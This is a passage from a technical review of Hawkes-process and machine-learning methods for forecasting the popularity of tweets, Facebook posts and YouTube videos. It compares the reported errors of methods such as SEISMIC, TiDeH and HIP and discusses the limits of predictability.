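This makes the model a simple family tree again, and Chen and Tan can compute its likelihood exactly and maximise it over all five parameters together. SEISMIC instead estimates p by smoothing, and TiDeH fits a curve to smoothed estimates. A full model can also be simulated forwards, which gives a median forecast as well as an average. The median and average can differ a lot, as in the example with 400 and 1,200 retweets.

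A full model can also fail a test of fit. If the intensity is right, replacing each retweet time with the accumulated intensity up to that time produces a Poisson process with rate 1. Chen and Tan checked this for 71,815 cascades. At the 1% significance level, the model passed for 92% of cascades with the first two hours of data and for 75% with the full seven days. This test is fairly lenient, since they fitted the parameters to the same data and many of the cascades are short.

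The fitted values, however, are hard to believe as a description of Twitter. In five sample cascades, the factor e^(−kt) fell to 1% within 19 seconds to four minutes. According to these fits, a retweet that comes an hour after the original triggers almost nothing, and nearly all later activity goes back to the original tweet and the first few minutes of retweets. For forecasting, this fast decay has much the same effect as SEISMIC's second correction, because it removes the late generations from the total.

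Chen and Tan compared the three methods on SEISMIC's 94,254 test tweets, with the count at seven days as the final size.

| Hours observed | Median error, Chen and Tan | Median error, SEISMIC | Median error, TiDeH |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19.1% | 22.8% | 23.7% |
| 4 | 13.9% | 18.6% | 17.1% |
| 8 | 9.5% | 13.1% | 9.3% |
| 12 | 7.3% | 10.6% | 5.9% |

Chen and Tan's model is the best of the three for early forecasts, and TiDeH is slightly better from eight hours on. TiDeH's results depend on the width of the window used to estimate p, which Chen and Tan chose by eye, so someone else might get different results.

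SEISMIC's error of 22.8% after two hours is well above the 15% after one hour in the original test, although both tests used the same tweets. This is probably partly because Chen and Tan made a forecast for every tweet, including those that had not yet reached 50 retweets. Their figure is the better guide to what a user should expect, though it still covers only tweets that ended with about 50 retweets or more.

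The low errors at 12 hours are less impressive than they look, because on average 80% of retweets have happened by then. A forecast of no further retweets would have a mean error of roughly 20%, compared with 11% for Chen and Tan, 16% for SEISMIC and 10% for TiDeH.

### Learning the correction from other posts

A forecaster can measure the formula's errors on earlier cascades and use them to correct new forecasts, without modelling why the errors occur. Mishra, Rizoiu and Xie (2016) did this in two stages in *Feature Driven and Point Process Approaches for Popularity Prediction*.

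They first fitted the marked power-law kernel from the *New York Times* example to each cascade separately. SEISMIC uses θ = 0.242 for every tweet, but the fitted values of θ for 17,146 cascades of news tweets ranged from nearly 0 to 2.8, with peaks at 0.01 and 0.34. Some of this spread must be noise, since many cascades are short.

The second stage rescales the predicted growth:

forecast = count so far + w × A / (1 − n),

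where A is the expected number of direct retweets still to come. A random forest, which averages the output of many decision trees, predicts the multiplier w from A, n, θ and c. Mishra and colleagues found that forecasts without w tended to be too high. They suggest that posts compete for a limited amount of attention, which a model of one cascade in isolation leaves out. The multiplier w does a similar job to SEISMIC's factor a, but it can differ between two tweets of the same age.

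On 30,463 cascades from SEISMIC's own data, the mean error after one hour was 30%, compared with 51% for SEISMIC. A few forecasts that are far too high can dominate such means. On news tweets after five minutes, SEISMIC's mean error was 1,113%, although its typical error was much smaller.

Mishra and colleagues also trained a random forest without any Hawkes model. Its inputs were simple features such as the number of retweets so far, the waiting times between them, the users' follower counts and the size of their past cascades. A hybrid model added the four Hawkes quantities to these features. The researchers trained the models on news tweets from the first half of July 2015 and tested them on tweets from the second half.

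| Method | Mean error after 10 minutes | Mean error after 1 hour |
|---|---|---|
| SEISMIC | 71% | 32% |
| Simple features | 22% | 17% |
| Hawkes with learned multiplier | 22% | 17% |
| Hybrid | 15% | 11% |

The Hawkes method had the lower median error but more large misses, so the mean errors were equal. The hybrid's advantage is the best evidence here that a fitted Hawkes model captures information the simple features miss. The gap between SEISMIC and the other methods is harder to interpret, because the others could learn from thousands of past cascades, while SEISMIC learned only a delay curve and its correction factors.

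The Hawkes quantities were less useful for predicting whether a cascade would double in size. After 25 tweets, a classifier that used them was 66% accurate, compared with 79% for one that used the simple features, and combining the two did not help.

A learned correction also makes it less important for the fitted parameters to be right. This is useful because estimates for the same cascade can differ widely. Mishra and colleagues report a branching ratio of 0.12 for a cascade that, judging by its poster and retweeters, is the *New York Times* example, for which Rizoiu and colleagues got 0.92.

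In *Popularity Prediction for Social Media over Arbitrary Time Horizons*, Haimovich, Karamshuk and colleagues (2022) stopped fitting a Hawkes process to individual posts. They worked at Meta, where content moderators need to know which flagged posts are about to spread. For the moderators, the views expected in the next six hours can matter more than the final total. Each forecast also has to take little computation, but SEISMIC goes through a post's whole history every time, and a Facebook post can have millions of views.

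They use the exponential kernel, for which the expected number of views has a closed form at any horizon. Suppose that no more views arrive from outside. The influence of past views decays at rate ω, which lowers the intensity by ωλ per unit of time. New views arrive at rate λ and each adds nω to the intensity, which raises it by nωλ. The expected intensity therefore falls exponentially at the net rate

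ρ = ω(1 − n),

and adding it up over the next δ units of time gives

expected new views = λ × (1 − e^(−ρδ)) / ρ,

where λ is the intensity now. Nothing else about the history matters. If a post is getting 500 views per hour and ρ is 0.05 per hour, the formula gives about 7,000 views over the next day and 10,000 in total.

Haimovich and colleagues train two sets of decision trees instead of estimating λ and ρ by maximum likelihood. The trees use 1,889 features of the post, the page that published it and the activity so far. One set predicts the number of new views over a fixed reference period, such as one day, and the other predicts ρ. The closed form then converts the forecast for that period into a forecast for any other. With ρ = 0.05 per hour, a forecast of 7,000 new views in one day becomes about 9,700 in three days. To train the second set, they need a value of ρ for each old post.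 One of their estimators is 1 divided by the average age of the post when its views arrived. If the average view came 20 hours after posting, this gives ρ = 0.05 per hour.

They tested forecasts of the final view count on 100,000 public posts from October 2020, which they followed for up to two months. The median error was 57%, against 70% for a version of SEISMIC adapted to Facebook. These errors are much larger than those for Twitter, but they aren't directly comparable because the Facebook forecasts were of views instead of retweets, and the test included posts with fewer than 1,000 views. The adapted SEISMIC did not have the 1,889 features, so its larger error is only weak evidence about which kernel is better.

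The test across time horizons is more informative because the competing models used the same kind of features. Haimovich and colleagues compared their method with models trained separately for each horizon, using 200,000 random posts from November 2019. Their best version, which combined three reference periods, was about as accurate as the separate models for horizons longer than a day. It also had a 7% lower median error on average than single models that took the horizon as an input. The exponential curve therefore seems to work well for extending a forecast from one period to another. Total views of the Facebook posts fell roughly exponentially over several days, apart from a daily cycle, and did not follow a power law, but Mishra and colleagues had found that a power law worked better on Twitter.

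This success is weak evidence that the posts spread by word of mouth. The closed form depends only on ρ, which combines the speed of reactions with the branching ratio. Quick reactions with a lot of sharing (ω = 1 per hour, n = 0.95) and slow reactions with much less sharing (ω = 0.1 per hour, n = 0.5) both give ρ = 0.05 per hour, and therefore the same forecast. A post that nobody shares would also get that forecast if its views faded by 5% per hour.

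## Errors that remain when every event time is known

Retweet forecasts made after an hour or two on Twitter typically missed by 15% to 25%, even though the exact time of every retweet so far was known. Some of this error is chance, since even a Hawkes process with known parameters has a random outcome. Some comes from estimating the branching ratio, because near criticality a slight error in the ratio changes the forecast a great deal. The model can also be wrong, for example about outside influences or how many people are left to reach.

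### Chance

One outside view starts a tree with an expected size of 1/(1 − n). To get the variance, let S be the size of the tree and K the founder's number of children, which has a Poisson distribution with mean n. Each child starts an independent tree with the same distribution as S, so

S = 1 + S₁ + S₂ + … + S_K.

The variance of a sum with a random number of terms has two parts. One is the expected number of terms times the variance of each term, and the other is the variance of the number of terms times the square of each term's mean. The variance of a Poisson distribution equals its mean, so

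Var S = n Var S + n / (1 − n)², which gives Var S = n / (1 − n)³.

At n = 0.8, the average tree has 5 events, with a standard deviation of 10. At n = 0.95, the average is 20 and the standard deviation is 87. Most trees are far from the average size. At n = 0.95, 39% of founders have no children and another 14% have one child that has none, so more than half of all trees contain only one or two events.

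Separate trees are independent, so their variances add. If 100 people reach a video from outside, the total is 500 ± 100 views at n = 0.8 and 2,000 ± 870 at n = 0.95 (± one standard deviation). With 10,000 outside views at n = 0.95, the total is 200,000 ± 8,700. The relative error falls from 44% to 4%, so chance alone matters little for large items, as long as no single event can have a large effect on the total.

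If the existing posts in a cascade are expected to trigger A more retweets directly, the variance of the total number still to come is A / (1 − n)³. The tweet used earlier to illustrate SEISMIC had 300 retweets, A = 60 and n = 0.8, which gave an uncorrected forecast of 600. Even if these values were exactly right and all retweeters had equally large audiences, the final count would have a standard deviation of 87 retweets.

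Unequal audiences make this worse. If the expected number of children varies between users with variance v, the variance of the tree size rises to (n + v) / (1 − n)³. In SEISMIC, the expected number of children is proportional to the follower count. Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, fitted a power law with α = 2.05 to follower counts on Twitter. At that exponent the mean is finite but the variance is not, since a finite variance requires α above 3. Real follower counts have a maximum (76 million at the time, for Katy Perry), so v is finite, but it depends almost entirely on a few huge accounts. Whether one of them retweets a post can decide how popular it becomes, and this uncertainty does not average out over a large number of ordinary retweets. The problem largely disappears if influence grows only with the logarithm of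 the follower count, as Chen and Tan assumed.

A standard deviation is a poor summary of such a lopsided distribution. O'Brien, Aleta and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying uncertainty in a predictive model for popularity dynamics*, derived the whole distribution of future sizes. They use a generating function G(t; x), a power series in which the coefficient of xᵐ is the probability that a tree of age t has m events. It satisfies

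G(t; x) = x exp( n ∫ h(w) [G(t − w; x) − 1] dw ), with w running from 0 to t.

The factor x counts the founder. The exponential combines the trees of the founder's children, whose number is Poisson. A child born at delay w has had t − w to grow its own tree. As t grows, the equation becomes G = x e^(n(G − 1)), which gives the same mean and variance as above.

For a discussion thread already under way, O'Brien and colleagues treat every existing comment as the start of a separate tree and count only its future growth. The generating function of a sum of independent numbers is the product of their generating functions, so they multiply the generating functions for all existing comments and for outside arrivals still to come, then recover the probabilities with a fast Fourier transform. This gives a 95% interval for any future date without simulating thousands of possible continuations.

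The method was tested on simulated threads. For each of two kernels, one exponential and one power-law, the test used a single simulated history up to time 10 and a million simulated continuations up to time 20. The calculated averages and 95% intervals closely matched the simulations. In a comparison of two histories of ten comments each, the one with several comments shortly before time 10 had the higher forecast and the higher upper limit.

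O'Brien and colleagues tested their method on simulated cascades and gave it the true parameters, so their intervals account only for chance. A forecaster with a real thread has to estimate n and the kernel first, and intervals that ignore the error in these estimates will be too narrow.

### Small errors in the branching ratio

At n = 0.95, each outside view leads to 20 views in total. If the forecaster estimates n as 0.93, the multiplier will be 14 instead, and if the estimate is 0.97, it will be 33. A small error in n changes the multiplier by a proportion roughly equal to the error divided by 1 − n. An error of 0.02 therefore changes the forecast by about 40% at n = 0.95, compared with 4% at n = 0.5.

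For popular items, error in the estimate of n matters more than chance variation because, unlike chance variation, it does not average out as an item grows. With 10,000 outside views and a true n of 0.95, the correct forecast is 200,000 views, with a standard deviation from chance of 8,700. An error of 0.02 in n changes that forecast to either 143,000 or 333,000.

Errors in estimating n also make forecasts too high on average. If the true n is 0.95 and a forecaster is equally likely to estimate it as 0.93 or 0.97, the average multiplier is 24, while the true multiplier is 20. This may be one reason Mishra and colleagues found that uncorrected Hawkes forecasts tended to be too high. SEISMIC avoids the worst cases by not forecasting supercritical cascades.

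More data should improve the estimate. For kernels with short memory, the error typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the length of the record, so a record four times as long halves it. Herrera-Marín (2026), in *Minimax and adaptive inference for branching ratios under long memory*, proved that no method can guarantee this when the memory is long and the exact form of the kernel is unknown. If the kernel's tail may be as heavy as a power law with θ below 1, the best guarantee is an error that shrinks as

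T^(−θ/(2θ+1)).

At θ = 0.4, the value that Crane and Sornette found for YouTube, halving the error takes a record about 23 times as long.

Slow reactions make the branching ratio n hard to estimate. If one view triggers another three months later, the second view looks just like an outside arrival. Moving the slowest part of the kernel into the background rate therefore lowers n but hardly changes how well the model fits the event times.

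Herrera-Marín measured this on simulated records of about 100,000 events, using a likelihood test to distinguish a process with n = 0.8 and θ = 0.6 from one with n = 0.78 and the same average event rate. When the second process had a kernel that was slightly weaker at all delays, the test chose the wrong process 2% of the time. When the second process instead lacked only the slowest part of the kernel, the test was wrong 40% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. These percentages are rough because there were only 30 simulated records of each process. The test used the exact parameters of both processes and the full history before each record began, neither of which a real forecaster has.

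A more flexible kernel does not solve the problem. When Herrera-Marín fitted a single exponential to longer simulated records, the average estimate of n was 0.61 instead of the true 0.8, and the estimated background rate was nearly twice the true one. A sum of eight exponentials gave 0.78, and adding more terms did not improve the fit. A power-law kernel of the correct form gave 0.80 and 0.79 in two runs. Assuming the correct form makes up for information missing from the data, but nobody knows the correct form for a real audience.

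These results concern a continuing stream of events with an unknown background rate, such as the views of an old video, where slow reactions can be mistaken for background events. A retweet cascade has no background rate, so this confusion cannot arise, but its slowest retweets have not yet happened when the forecast is made.

### Outside changes that look like sharing

So far the background rate has been assumed constant. Researchers in finance, who fit Hawkes processes to price changes, have argued for years about what happens when it varies. They read n as the share of market activity that responds to earlier activity rather than to news. Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud concluded in 2013 that n was close to 1 for futures on the S&P 500 share index. Filimonov and Sornette (2013), in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model*, replied that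 changes in the background rate alone could produce this result.

Researchers simulated a market in which no event triggers any other. For each trading day from 1998 to 2012, they generated a Poisson process with that day's actual average rate of price changes. They joined the days into two-month series and fitted a Hawkes process with a constant background rate. The true n was 0, but the fitted n stayed around 1 for almost the whole period. When they left out days with unusually short trading hours, the fitted n was still above 0.8.

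The fit goes wrong because a busy day has more events than a constant background rate can account for. In the model, the extra events can only be triggered by earlier ones, and keeping activity high all day this way requires a slow kernel and a branching ratio n near 1. Smaller changes in the event rate have the same effect, as Filimonov and Sornette found when they joined two simulated Hawkes processes end to end.

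| Simulated data | True n | Fitted n |
|---|---|---|
| Background rate differs by 40% between the halves | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Background rate differs by 60% between the halves | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| n differs between the halves | 0.5, then 0.3 | 0.8 |
| n differs between the halves | 0.5, then 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Background rate follows actual daily market activity | 0.3 | often above 1 |

The usual test of fit, which Chen and Tan applied to their retweet cascades, did not reject the false fits to the market simulations, so passing it is little evidence that the estimated n is right.

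Filimonov and Sornette studied only financial and simulated data, but nothing in the argument is specific to markets. Suppose that nobody shares a certain video. A platform changes its recommendation rules, and the video goes from 1,000 views a day in one month to 3,000 a day in the next. A shortcut from Hardiman and Bouchaud (2014), in *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process*, shows roughly what a Hawkes model would make of this. They estimate n from the counts in windows of equal length as

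n ≈ 1 − √(mean / variance).

The daily counts have a mean of 2,000 and a variance of about 1,002,000, so the estimate is n = 0.96. This implies that 10,000 extra outside views would lead to more than 200,000 views in total, when the true total would be 10,000. For a video whose daily views also triple, but from 10 to 30, the same formula gives n = 0.59, so the more popular video looks far more contagious.

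Hardiman and Bouchaud devised the shortcut partly in reply to Filimonov and Sornette, who had also criticised the choice of kernel and the search for the best-fitting parameters, neither of which the shortcut needs. Applied to S&P futures in 2010, it gave values of n that approached 1 as the windows became longer. This result answers the objection about kernels but not the one about the background rate, which the shortcut assumes is constant. Hardiman and Bouchaud removed the regular daily pattern of trading and attributed all other slow changes in activity to self-excitation. They accept that n = 1 follows only if markets are Hawkes processes.

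Filimonov and Sornette's earlier, lower estimates of n, 0.7 to 0.8, used periods of no more than tens of minutes. With windows of 10 to 30 seconds, the shortcut gives values similar to theirs but misses any triggering that takes longer. A short window therefore leaves out slow word of mouth, but lengthening it lets in changes from outside.

Letting the background rate b(t) vary creates the opposite risk. Filimonov and Sornette warn that if b(t) follows the total activity too closely, the fit will attribute nearly everything to outside causes and n will fall towards 0. It is better to know when the outside changes happened. On September 18, 2007, for example, trading jumped when the US Federal Reserve announced an interest rate of 4.75% instead of the 5% investors expected. Filimonov and Sornette exclude days with such scheduled announcements from their estimates.

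The nearest equivalent for a video would be a log of when the platform promoted or recommended it. But part of the traffic from recommendations is itself endogenous, and even with the log, someone outside the platform would have little chance of working out how much.

### Finite audiences

The standard Hawkes process also places no limit on how many people can share an item. *SIR-Hawkes* (Rizoiu, Mishra and colleagues, 2017) corrects this by borrowing from the SIR model of epidemics, in which people are susceptible, infected or recovered. Each infected person infects others at a rate β times the share of the population that is still susceptible, and recovers at a rate γ. For a tweet, an infection is a retweet, and recovery is when that retweet stops attracting further retweets.

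Nobody observes the recoveries. However, someone infected at time tᵢ is still infectious at time t with probability e^(−γ(t − tᵢ)). Averaging over the unseen recovery times gives the expected rate of new infections,

(1 − R/M) × Σ β e^(−γ(t − tᵢ)),

where R is the number of people infected so far and M is the size of the population. The sum is a Hawkes intensity with an exponential kernel, decay rate ω = γ and branching ratio n = β/γ. The factor in front is the share of the audience still left. Rizoiu and colleagues named the resulting process HawkesN. It becomes an ordinary Hawkes process when M is infinite.

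With a finite audience, a branching ratio above 1 no longer implies an infinite cascade. The link to SIR also provides a way to calculate the distribution of final sizes:

1. Estimate how many of the people who have retweeted are still infectious, using the exponential decay.
2. If s people are still susceptible, the next change is a new retweet with probability ns / (ns + M), and otherwise a recovery.
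3. Follow all the possible sequences until nobody is infectious, and add up the probabilities of each final size.

Rizoiu and colleagues applied this to a cascade of tweets about a news article, with M set to 80. Before the first retweet, the distribution of final sizes had one peak near zero and a smaller one around 65, so the tweet would probably either get almost no retweets or reach most of its audience. After 27 events, only the upper peak was left. A forecast of the average size made at the start would have fallen between the peaks, where the cascade was unlikely to end up. But they showed this for only one cascade, and two clear peaks require n to be well above 1. A subcritical cascade has only the peak at small sizes.

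The SIR and HawkesN models match only in their average rates. In the SIR model, people who stay infectious for a long time infect many others, so the number of children varies more than in a Hawkes process. With n = 2 and a large population, an SIR outbreak dies out early half the time, while a Hawkes cascade does so only 20% of the time. Using the SIR calculation for HawkesN therefore overestimates the chance that a cascade dies out early.

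Rizoiu and colleagues compared HawkesN with an ordinary Hawkes process on three collections of retweet cascades, including SEISMIC's. They fitted both models to the first part of each cascade and measured how probable the remaining retweets were under each. With 80% of the cascade observed, HawkesN did better on the median cascade in all three collections. Its average score was about the same as the ordinary process's in two collections and worse in the third, made up of tweets about YouTube videos. The researchers suggest the reason is that people keep sharing some old videos, such as music, long after a finite audience should have run out. They did not report errors in the final size, so it is unclear whether HawkesN predicts it better.

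The audience size M is hard to estimate early on, because a limit has little effect on growth until the cascade gets near it. In simulations with M = 100 and all other parameters known, 42% of cascades gave no valid estimate of M after a tenth of their events. Accurate estimates required about half the cascade. HawkesN removes the infinite forecasts at n = 1, but the difficulty of estimating M is a serious drawback for forecasting, because the final size of a large supercritical cascade is roughly proportional to M. Rizoiu and colleagues suggest estimating M from similar past cascades instead.

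### How much anyone could predict

Better models might reduce these errors, but some would remain because of chance. Martin and colleagues tried to find out how close forecasters already are to that limit. They made their predictions before each cascade started, when a forecaster knows only who is posting and what they are posting.

Martin and colleagues collected 852 million tweets from February 2015 with links to 100 popular English-language websites, and counted retweets until the end of March. Fewer than 3% of the cascades reached 10 retweeting users. The researchers trained random forests on the first three weeks of tweets and tested them on the last week. They measured accuracy by R², the share of the variance in cascade size that the predictions explain, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average.

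| Information used | R² |
|---|---|
| Content only, including past retweets of the same link | below 0.05 |
| Basic facts about the user, such as follower count | about 0.2 |
| The same, plus the user's topics and average past retweets | 0.42 |
| The same, for tweets with complete information | up to 0.48 |

The best models left more than half of the variance unexplained. A model using only the user's average number of past retweets did almost as well as one using all the features. Martin and colleagues conclude that more features are unlikely to help much, and that much of the remaining error is probably due to chance.

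This argument is suggestive but not conclusive. Accuracy can also level off because the added features repeat information the model already has. The features described content only by the website, its subject category, a spam score and a topic inferred from the title of the linked page, so a model that could judge the article or picture itself might do better. However, past retweets of the same link measure its appeal directly, at least for links that people had posted before, and including them improved accuracy little.

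To separate error due to chance from error due to missing information, Martin and colleagues simulated 8 billion cascades on an artificial network of 7 million users. The simulation let them repeat a cascade with the same user and equally contagious content and measure how much its size varied. When all content was equally contagious, at a level that matched the average cascade size on Twitter, a forecaster with perfect knowledge of the user and content reached an R² of about 0.93. When contagiousness varied by just 15% around its average of 0.2 new infections per person, R² fell to 0.60, even for a forecaster who knew the exact value for every post. This is probably because some posts were then more contagious, and such posts produce larger and much less predictable cascades. The n / (1 − n)³ formula shows the same effect in a simpler setting.

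Imperfect knowledge lowered the limit further. At an average contagiousness of 0.3, R² was 0.8 when the forecaster's estimates had a typical error of 20%, and below 0.6 when the error was 30%. No forecaster could hope for errors this small before anyone has seen the post. Martin and colleagues therefore think the realistic limit is not far above the R² of 0.48 they achieved.

The simulations are strong evidence that a limit exists, but they do not establish its value. The value changes greatly with the assumed variation in contagiousness, which nobody has measured directly. Martin and colleagues also note that their network leaves out clusters of friends and limited attention, and that R² depends heavily on a few very large cascades. A forecaster who only wants to identify the most popular posts might face a different limit.

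Later theoretical work supports the role of chance but does not establish how large that role is. The two-peaked distribution in *SIR-Hawkes* and the wide intervals that O'Brien and colleagues calculated both show how uncertain a cascade's outcome can be even when its parameters are known.

The figure of 0.48 also does not limit the Hawkes forecasts in the previous section, because they use the first minutes or hours of a cascade. By then some of the chance events have already happened, and a forecaster can see whether a large account has retweeted the post. Martin and colleagues call this "peeking" and agree that it gives much better forecasts. But they argue that nobody can learn from it how to make a successful post, since it only predicts that a post will be popular tomorrow because it is popular today.

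## Forecasting from daily counts and promotion

Forecasters can't apply the retweet methods to YouTube videos because they have only daily view counts. In 2014 YouTube also published daily counts of how often viewers used the share button to post a video elsewhere. In *Expecting to be HIP*, Rizoiu, Xie and colleagues introduced the Hawkes Intensity Process (HIP), a model that uses both series. HIP treats either the shares or tweets that link to the video as outside promotion, and calculates how many views should follow.

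### The expected intensity

The intensity λ(t) depends on the exact times of past views, which daily data don't give. HIP replaces it with the expected intensity ξ(t), which is λ(t) averaged over all the histories the process could have had. Let s(t) be the amount of recorded promotion and μ the number of views that each unit of promotion brings directly, so that the background rate is μ s(t). The rest of the equation follows in three steps:

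1. Divide the past into short intervals of length δ. Given the history before time u, a view falls in the interval at u with probability λ(u)δ.
2. Such a view adds φ(t − u) to the intensity at time t, so the interval contributes λ(u) δ φ(t − u) on average.
3. Averaging over histories turns λ(u) into ξ(u), and adding up the intervals gives an integral.

The kernel is the marked power law κ d^β / (τ + c)^(1+θ). Averaging κ d^β over all users, whose follower counts d have a density proportional to d^(−α), gives a constant C = κ(α − 1)/(α − β − 1). The result is

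ξ(t) = μ s(t) + C ∫ ξ(t − τ)(τ + c)^−(1+θ) dτ, with τ running from 0 to t.

This equation has the same form as the one for the response function K, but K describes the response to a single view, while here promotion continues over time. HIP can therefore produce curves with several rises and falls, which do not fit any of Crane and Sornette's classes of decay.

Because the expected intensity is an average, it depends only on the promotion and the parameters. Unlike the intensity of a Hawkes process, it doesn't respond to an unexpected burst of views. It also gives a single number for each day, with no indication of how far the actual count might differ by chance.

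### Fitting it to daily data

With one value per day, the integral becomes a sum over earlier days:

ξ[t] = μ s[t] + C Σ ξ[t − τ](τ + c)^−(1+θ), with τ = 1, 2, …, t.

The sum starts with the previous day's views, so if a viewer shares a video with a friend who watches it the same day, the model attributes the friend's view to μ. As a result, μ mixes direct responses to promotion with same-day word of mouth.

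Shares and tweets are only part of the promotion a video gets. To allow for the rest, HIP adds γ views on day 0, as an initial shock, and η views on every later day. Each video has six parameters: μ, C, θ, c, γ and η. The researchers choose them to minimise half the sum of squared differences between the model's daily views, ξ[t], and the observed daily views. They calculate each day's ξ from the model's own values for earlier days, not from the observed counts, because they want the model to reproduce the whole curve from the promotion alone.

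They start the search from eight random points and keep the best solution. A penalty discourages large values of μ, C, γ and η. They set its strength by fitting days 1 to 75 and checking the result on days 76 to 90. Because the errors are squared, a 10% miss on a day with 10,000 views counts 10,000 times as much as one on a day with 100 views. A large burst at launch can therefore dominate the fit, even though the forecast concerns the quieter months afterwards.

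For example, if μ = 50, θ = 1, c = 1 and C = 0.72, with no unseen influence, each view leads to 0.72/2² = 0.18 views the next day and 0.72/3² = 0.08 the day after that. The video gets ten shares on day 0, none on day 1 and five on day 2.

| Day | Shares | Direct views | Views triggered by earlier days | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.18 × 500 = 90 | 90 |
| 2 | 5 | 250 | 0.18 × 90 + 0.08 × 500 = 56 | 306 |

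The model is linear. Twice as much promotion brings twice as many views, a week's delay in promotion delays the resulting views by a week, and the effects of separate promotions add up. In the example, the first ten shares alone would give 500, 90 and 56 views, and the later five shares alone would give 250 views on day 2. Adding the two series reproduces the table.

Because the model is linear, its response to a single unit of input determines its response to any input. One direct view leads to 0.18 views the next day, 0.11 the day after, and so on. The sum over all days, including the first view itself, is the endogenous response A, here 1.87. One share yields a total of μA, or 93 views. The 15 shares should therefore bring 1,400 views in total, 896 of them in the first three days.

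In continuous time, the branching ratio is n = C/(θ c^θ) and A = 1/(1 − n). For the example, this gives n = 0.72 and A = 3.6, nearly twice the daily model's A, because the integral includes triggering within the first day and the daily sum does not. The researchers avoid this inconsistency by running the daily model for 10,000 days to calculate A, but the formula for n does not describe the daily model they fitted.

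### The map of videos

*Expecting to be HIP* plots each video on an "endo-exo map", with A on the horizontal axis and μ on the vertical axis. Two videos at the same point should respond equally to promotion, so any difference in their views should come from how much promotion they received. For example, a gaming video and a compilation of ice bucket challenges lie close together on the map. The gaming video had 634,370 views and 351 shares after 120 days, compared with 137,481 views and 109 shares for the compilation. The gaming video therefore had 3.2 times the shares and 4.6 times the views.

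How the most popular videos differ from the rest depends on the category. In Film & Animation, the top 5% tend to have a higher μ, meaning each share directly brings more views. In Gaming, they mainly have a higher A, meaning each view leads to more later views.

*Whose Advantage?* (2022), a comparison of attention to controversial topics on YouTube and Twitter, uses the total yield to measure the views a video gains per tweet. Unlike a simple ratio of views to tweets, the yield also counts views expected after the 120 days of data. The yield is often below one for videos that spam accounts tweet about.

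At the bottom of the map, the researchers found 549 videos that yielded fewer than 0.001 views per share, which they call unpromotable. *Online Popularity under Promotion* (Rizoiu and Xie, 2017) raised the limit to one view per share, which made 3,798 of the 13,738 videos unpromotable through shares and 4,577 through tweets. The label is too strong, because a video whose past shares brought no visible increase in views might still respond to an advertisement shown to a different audience. One video blog, for example, has a fitted μ of about 3 × 10^−15, which only means that its daily views did not rise and fall with its shares, so the fit attributed all the views to unseen influence.

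The individual parameters are harder to interpret than the yield, partly because different combinations can fit the same daily counts almost equally well. HIP lets θ differ between videos, which seems sensible because Mitchell and Cates found YouTube's decay exponents too varied for a single Hawkes process. But the fitted values are so large that they are difficult to take literally as exponents of human memory. The most common is about 3.4 and the mean is about 16, while Crane and Sornette's value for YouTube was 0.4. News videos do have a higher mean θ than music videos (19.5 against 15.0), which fits the idea that people forget news sooner.

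### The forecasting test

The researchers collected 1.06 billion tweets that mentioned YouTube between May 29 and December 26, 2014, and found 81.9 million different videos in them. They kept 13,738 videos that were uploaded by August 9, were still online with public statistics, and had at least 100 shares and 100 tweets. These videos were generally among the top 5% in a broader sample of 16.4 million, and a quarter were music videos.

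They fitted HIP to the first 90 days of each video separately and forecast its views over days 91 to 120. For comparison, they trained a linear regression on other videos, using daily views from the first 90 days and the daily promotion. Both methods received the actual promotion for days 91 to 120.

The test measured errors in percentiles. If a video's forecast views put it at the 60th percentile and its actual views put it at the 65th, the error is 5%.

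| Videos | Promotion used | Mean error, HIP | Mean error, regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 13,738 | Shares | 4.96% | 6.94% |
| All 13,738 | Tweets | 5.35% | 6.94% |
| 4,006 with a later promotion shock | Shares | 5.11% | 9.24% |

With shares as the measure of promotion, HIP's mean error over all videos was 29% lower than the regression's. The median errors were closer, at 3% for HIP and 3.75% for the regression, so much of HIP's advantage came from fewer large errors. HIP's forecasts were within ten percentile points for 87% of videos, compared with 78% for the regression.

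The comparison on videos with a shock is less convincing than it looks. Because the regression was sensitive to outliers, the researchers removed videos whose views in days 91 to 120 were double those in days 61 to 90 before training it. The regression therefore had little chance to learn about late bursts, but the researchers then tested it on videos where such bursts are likely.

It's also unclear how large the shocks were. The main text defines a shock as a day on which shares exceed their earlier mean by 100 standard deviations, but the appendix uses ten times the variance. For a video with one share every ten days, the first rule requires about 30 shares in a day, while the second requires only two. The second rule seems more likely, since 29% of all the videos qualified.

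Percentiles are useful for ranking videos, but a small error in percentile can be a large error in views. View counts among the top 2.5% of videos in the dataset vary by more than a factor of ten, so a forecast for one of them could be ten times too low and still miss by less than 2.5 percentile points. That difference would matter a lot to an advertiser paying per view.

### Knowing the future promotion

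HIP estimates how many views a video will get if it receives a certain number of shares. The researchers distinguish this conditional forecast from a prediction made without knowledge of future promotion. Rizoiu and Xie later measured how much knowing the future promotion helped prediction.

| Method | Information about promotion after day 90 | Mean error |
|---|---|---|
| HIP | None, so only past promotion has effects | 8.37% |
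| HIP | Assumed equal to the previous month's | 8.12% |
| Regression on past views | None | 7.07% |
| Regression on past views and shares | Actual daily shares | 6.94% |
| HIP | Actual total shares | 4.98% |

Without the actual future shares, HIP does worse than a regression on past views alone. Nearly all of the gain from having those shares comes from knowing the month's total, since knowing their daily timing reduces the error by only another 0.04 points.

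Knowing a month's share count reveals something about that month's views, because people who share a video have usually just watched it. If a television programme shows a clip and a million people look up the video, many of them will share it. The month's share count will then show that the video had many views, whatever effect the shares had. This would not be a problem if the shares were decided in advance, like an advertising budget.

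*Expecting to be HIP* used Granger causality tests to look for the direction of influence between views and shares. These tests check whether the past of one series improves predictions of another beyond what the second series' own past allows. At a strict significance level, views helped predict shares but not the reverse for 833 of the 13,738 videos, shares helped predict views but not the reverse for 537, and each helped predict the other for 253. For most of the videos, the tests found no predictive effect in either direction.

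The researchers reasonably conclude that the tests show no consistent direction. Rizoiu and Xie go further and cite the absence of Granger causality to support using shares as a stand-in for promotion, but it does not justify that use. The tests use earlier days to predict later ones, so they cannot show which came first when views and shares rise on the same day. When the tests found influence in only one direction, it more often ran from views to shares.

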